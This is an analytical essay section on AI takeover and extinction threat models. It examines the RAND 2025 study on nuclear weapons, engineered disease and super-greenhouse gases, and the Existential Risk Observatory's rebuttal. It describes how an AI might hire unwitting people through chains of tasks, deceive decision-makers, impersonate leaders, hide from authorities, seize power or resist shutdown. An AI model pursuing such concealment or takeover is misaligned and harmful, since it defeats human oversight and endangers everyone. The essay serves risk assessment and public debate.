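Secrecy gets harder as a conspiracy grows. Suppose each accomplice has a 1% chance per year of going to the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that none of n accomplices does so in t years is 0.99ⁿᵗ. Ten people would have a 61% chance of keeping the secret for five years, but 100 people would have less than a 1% chance.

One informer wouldn't necessarily stop the AI. The authorities might not believe the story, or might find only one of several sites. Threats could keep some people quiet, but they give others a reason to look for help. The AI could also deal with each person separately so that nobody knows much.

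Money would limit a small operation less than a large one. A thousand skilled workers at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which a successful software company could afford, but it couldn't pay the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep today's AI running.

The need for skilled workers is another obstacle. Even if AI guidance makes workers as productive as Forethought expects, a team building a power plant or a weapon has to discuss problems nobody planned for, and experienced engineers can often work out what a machine is for. Dividing the job into pieces small enough to hide its purpose slows the work and causes more mistakes.

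### Workers who don't know whom they serve

The best reply to these objections is that most of the people involved wouldn't be conspirators. Employees often don't know who ultimately owns their company, and a builder doesn't need to know what the tenant will do with a warehouse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. The agent can also pass tasks down a chain, so that the person at the bottom knows nothing about the plan.

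Ordinary organizations have kept big secrets this way. The United States built the first atomic bombs with more than 100,000 workers, most of whom didn't know what they were making. But those workers knew they worked for their own government, which could guard whole towns. The scientists who designed the bomb had to know what it was, and at least two of them passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

An AI therefore benefits most from people's ignorance while its work looks lawful. It could plausibly get unsuspecting people to build the data center, buy the spare chips and run the robot factory that Karnofsky's headquarters would need. People who had to arrest a government or fire on a crowd would know they were doing something extraordinary. They might still do it if they believed the orders came from a legitimate leader, so an AI would have a much better chance if it could win over or impersonate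 someone soldiers already obey.

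## Could an AI kill everyone with the means that exist today?

An AI with enough human helpers might not need to invent anything, because people have already built weapons and industries that could kill billions. In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND studied whether an AI could use such means to kill every human. They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons and couldn't settle the question for disease. They concluded that deliberately overheating the planet could do it, but that would take a huge industrial effort that the AI would have to hide.

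Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, summarized the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. It considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse that left survivors didn't count as extinction.

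Vermeer is skeptical of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%. A described scenario at least gives people something to check. But while one good scenario would refute the hypothesis, failing to find one proves little, because three people can test only the ideas that occur to them. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar. A plan with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone arguably wouldn't meet it, so the hypothesis could survive even if AI posed a serious risk of extinction.

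### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to their use. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission.

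Even if an AI launched every warhead, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, because people live in too many places. The fallout couldn't make all the world's usable farmland radioactive either. The remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Vermeer writes that even an attack on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

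The death toll could still exceed any in history. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. That would leave around three billion alive.

These figures are very uncertain. The largest war in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) involves 2,000 warheads, about a sixth of the world's total, so RAND's conclusion about all 12,000 concerns a much larger war. The National Academies found that gaps in knowledge about fires, ecosystems and human behavior prevent precise estimates of any nuclear war's effects. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* adds that scientists' judgments about these effects have partly reflected the incentives of the institutions they work for.

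The uncertainty matters more for estimating how many billions would die than for judging whether anyone would survive. To cause extinction, a nuclear winter would have to kill everyone even in the least affected regions, including people with stored food or access to the sea. RAND's conclusion that nuclear weapons alone probably couldn't do this seems sound.

### Disease

The RAND team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity.

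The survivors' locations matter as well as their number. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 and most villages would have none. They would have to find each other, grow food and raise children. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that is already extinct, and scattered survivors could fall into the first group. An untouched island community of 5,000 might have better prospects than 800,000 strangers spread across the world.

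The team thought it was probably possible to engineer diseases that killed nearly everyone who caught them. The main limitation was reaching people. If a disease reaches a share a of a population N and kills a share d of those it reaches, the number of survivors is:

S = N × (1 − a × d)

If a disease kills everyone it reaches (d = 1) but misses one person in 1,000 (a = 0.999), 8.2 million people survive. Communities that learned of such a disease would isolate themselves, so an AI would need another way to kill them.

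*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate, describes one skeptic's view that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information, and that making biological weapons takes practical expertise AI can't supply. The skeptic adds that even capable attackers avoid these weapons because they can't protect themselves and because international agreements ban them.

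An AI can't get sick, so fear of infection wouldn't deter it from spreading a disease. But if it still depended on people to run its power plants, it would have a reason for restraint, because those people could catch it. The RAND team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and didn't rule it out.

### Heating the planet

According to the team, ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat per ton than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tons of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

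Releasing gases that change the whole atmosphere was the hardest case to dismiss, because the change would reach even people on remote islands, who would have some protection from a plague. The Sociable quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The study also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental, since people could release the gases without it.

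The main obstacle is the amount of gas needed. If the total were 300 million tons, factories would have to release 30 million tons a year for ten years. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tons a year of a banned industrial gas, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The heating plan would release more than 2,000 times as much each year. Scientists would almost certainly notice, although the releases reported in 2018 had begun several years earlier.

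Noticing the plan wouldn't stop it if nobody could close the factories. The plan is therefore very unlikely to work for an AI hiding from the authorities, but much more feasible for an AI that controlled the authorities.

### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team drew four requirements from the three cases. The AI would have to aim for human extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it, and it would have to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

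Today's AI clearly lacks the last of these, since most data centers would probably lose power within days without people. Current systems can't cause humanity to lose control either, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

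The requirement to survive without people doesn't fit the heating case well. According to The Sociable, the study listed only three minimum capabilities for it: large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective of extinction. Once there was enough gas in the air, the planet would keep heating even if every computer stopped. An AI that didn't care about its own future could therefore succeed even if it couldn't survive without people, provided it released enough gas before society collapsed.

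The claim that an AI would need to aim for extinction can also be disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic behavior doesn't require malice, since an AI might seek resources or resist shutdown simply to complete some other task. The RAND team argues that none of its three scenarios could cause extinction by accident, because each needs sustained, deliberate effort to overcome large obstacles. That argument is convincing for those three, but it wouldn't apply to a vast robot economy whose waste heat made the planet uninhabitable, since people might then die as a side effect of growth. No such economy exists, so this possibility lies outside the RAND study's question.

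### Why robots matter for the last survivors

An AI could use people for much of the early work in a disease scenario. The Sociable reports that the study required either human assistance or "the availability of generally capable robotics". Once the attack succeeds, human helpers could no longer substitute for robots, because they would be dying, isolating themselves or realizing what they had done. Someone or something would still have to reach communities on islands, in mountain valleys and at polar stations.

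Robots would probably have to do this without the infrastructure that AI currently depends on, which the team expected to "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Small drones and humanoid robots couldn't reach a remote island, and larger aircraft would need fuel, runways and maintenance to get there.

Today's robots can't do this on their own. Vermeer and colleagues wrote a few months after the extinction study that a generally capable robot run by AGI could plausibly appear in the near future, although many problems remained. Even then, the AI would need large numbers of such robots, already deployed around the world and able to maintain each other.

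Humanity could still die out even if an attack left some survivors. According to the study, an attacker could combine several methods, so each would have to achieve less, and a small population would be less resilient to the next natural disaster. This lower resilience makes Vermeer's 800,000 figure less reassuring, because a group that could rebuild under good conditions might not survive a drought or an epidemic.

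### No hurry after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that the study asked its questions in the wrong order, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and can do what they like afterwards.

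The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI might therefore need to kill very few people to take control. Once in power, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory adds that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they didn't resist, or steal money and hire the people it needed.

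A commenter below the post goes further, arguing that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another and that many genocides have required little technology. The commenter adds that there would be "no hurry", because an AI that had taken control would probably keep it and could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The Rotterdam comparison supports the claim that few deaths can bring about surrender, but it leaves out how the Germans turned surrender into control. They already had an army in the country, and they governed largely through Dutch officials and police. An AI that frightened a government into surrendering would still need soldiers, police or robots to enforce its orders. It would also have to stay in power far longer than the Germans, who ruled for five years.

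Getting people to kill each other has a limit too, because the killers survive. An AI could divide the survivors again and again, but nobody would be left to kill the last group, whose members might also notice the pattern. However, that group would be small and the AI would know where it was, so killing its members would take far fewer machines than hunting scattered communities.

### Where the two sides really disagree

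One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could cause extinction, the reader argued, and losing control of AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reader also wanted a concrete counterexample, since even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools. But the reader thought RAND had overestimated how much robots would need to improve, because existing drones might already be good enough for some of the work.

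The reader is right about the warheads, but the four requirements become much easier to meet once an AI is in power, as the table shows.

| Requirement | AI acting in secret today | AI already in power |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Possible, but nobody has shown that any AI has it | Not guaranteed, since a ruling AI might have no reason to kill people |
| Control of key physical systems | It would have to seize them | It could simply order people to operate them |
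| Human help and concealment | It would have to deceive or pay people for years | It could compel help, and it would have less need to hide |
| Operating without people | Impossible with current machines | Impossible at first, but it could have people build the machines |

Vermeer's conclusion that extinction would be "immensely challenging" therefore applies mainly to an AI that people can still stop. The Observatory's claim that an AI in power could take its time assumes that people have already failed to stop it, so both could be right. They disagree more directly about how hard it would be to gain that power, which the extinction study didn't examine.

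They also disagree about method. The Observatory says the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate, and that RAND was trying to predict the thinking of something much smarter than its own researchers. But judging what 12,000 warheads can do doesn't require predicting an AI's thinking, because soot and radiation behave the same way whoever launches the weapons. The objection is much stronger against the list of three means, because a smarter AI might find a fourth.

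The Observatory criticizes the study for requiring "prevalence" of "generally capable robots" when an AI could hire people instead. But the study allows for human help as an alternative, so the two mostly agree about the start of an attack. An AI would still need robots after its human helpers were gone.

A skeptic in *Why They Disagree* argues, much as AI Impacts does, that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would not survive the collapse of civilization, and adds that some people would outlive the AI. An AI in power could avoid this by keeping civilization running until it no longer needed people, though people could use that time to resist.

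### What the study leaves out

The RAND study covers only extinction, so even a nuclear war that killed five billion people would count as a failed attempt. The Observatory points out that the study treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorized control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and dismisses them as extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. A reader of the Observatory's post suggested asking skeptics how many people an AI could kill at most. The question is useful because someone who thinks an AI could kill most people has reason to support many of the same precautions as someone who thinks it could kill everyone.

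The study also barely covers technologies that don't yet exist, such as self-copying nanotechnology. If someone invented a new weapon, the study's conclusions about existing weapons would still be true, but they would no longer settle whether an AI could kill everyone.

It also leaves out a lasting loss of control in which people survive. An AI wouldn't have to hunt down isolated communities to bring this about, and it might not need robots, since people could do the work. The Debrief reports that experts on a RAND panel disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's future. Two doubted that it currently poses an irreversible threat, and one of them stressed how resilient people have been over millions of years. The other two thought it did pose a threat, and noted that extinction isn't the only catastrophic effect AI could have. Human resilience is a much better argument against extinction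 than against permanent rule by AI, because a population can survive for centuries without regaining its freedom.

Public estimates of doom are hard to compare because some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Axios reports estimates ranging from 10–20%, by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such estimates wild guesses. RAND's findings could justify lowering an estimate of extinction from existing weapons, but they are little reason to lower one that includes AI takeover.

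Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution, saying a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. His physical analysis doesn't support that conclusion. Someone could value the benefits highly and still want to delay them, especially since his study didn't rule out two of its three extinction scenarios.

His other recommendations, which don't depend on that argument, are fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and more research on AI safety. The first three would make it harder for anyone to kill billions of people, whether or not an AI was involved. They would do little to stop an AI that tried to rule people and keep them alive.
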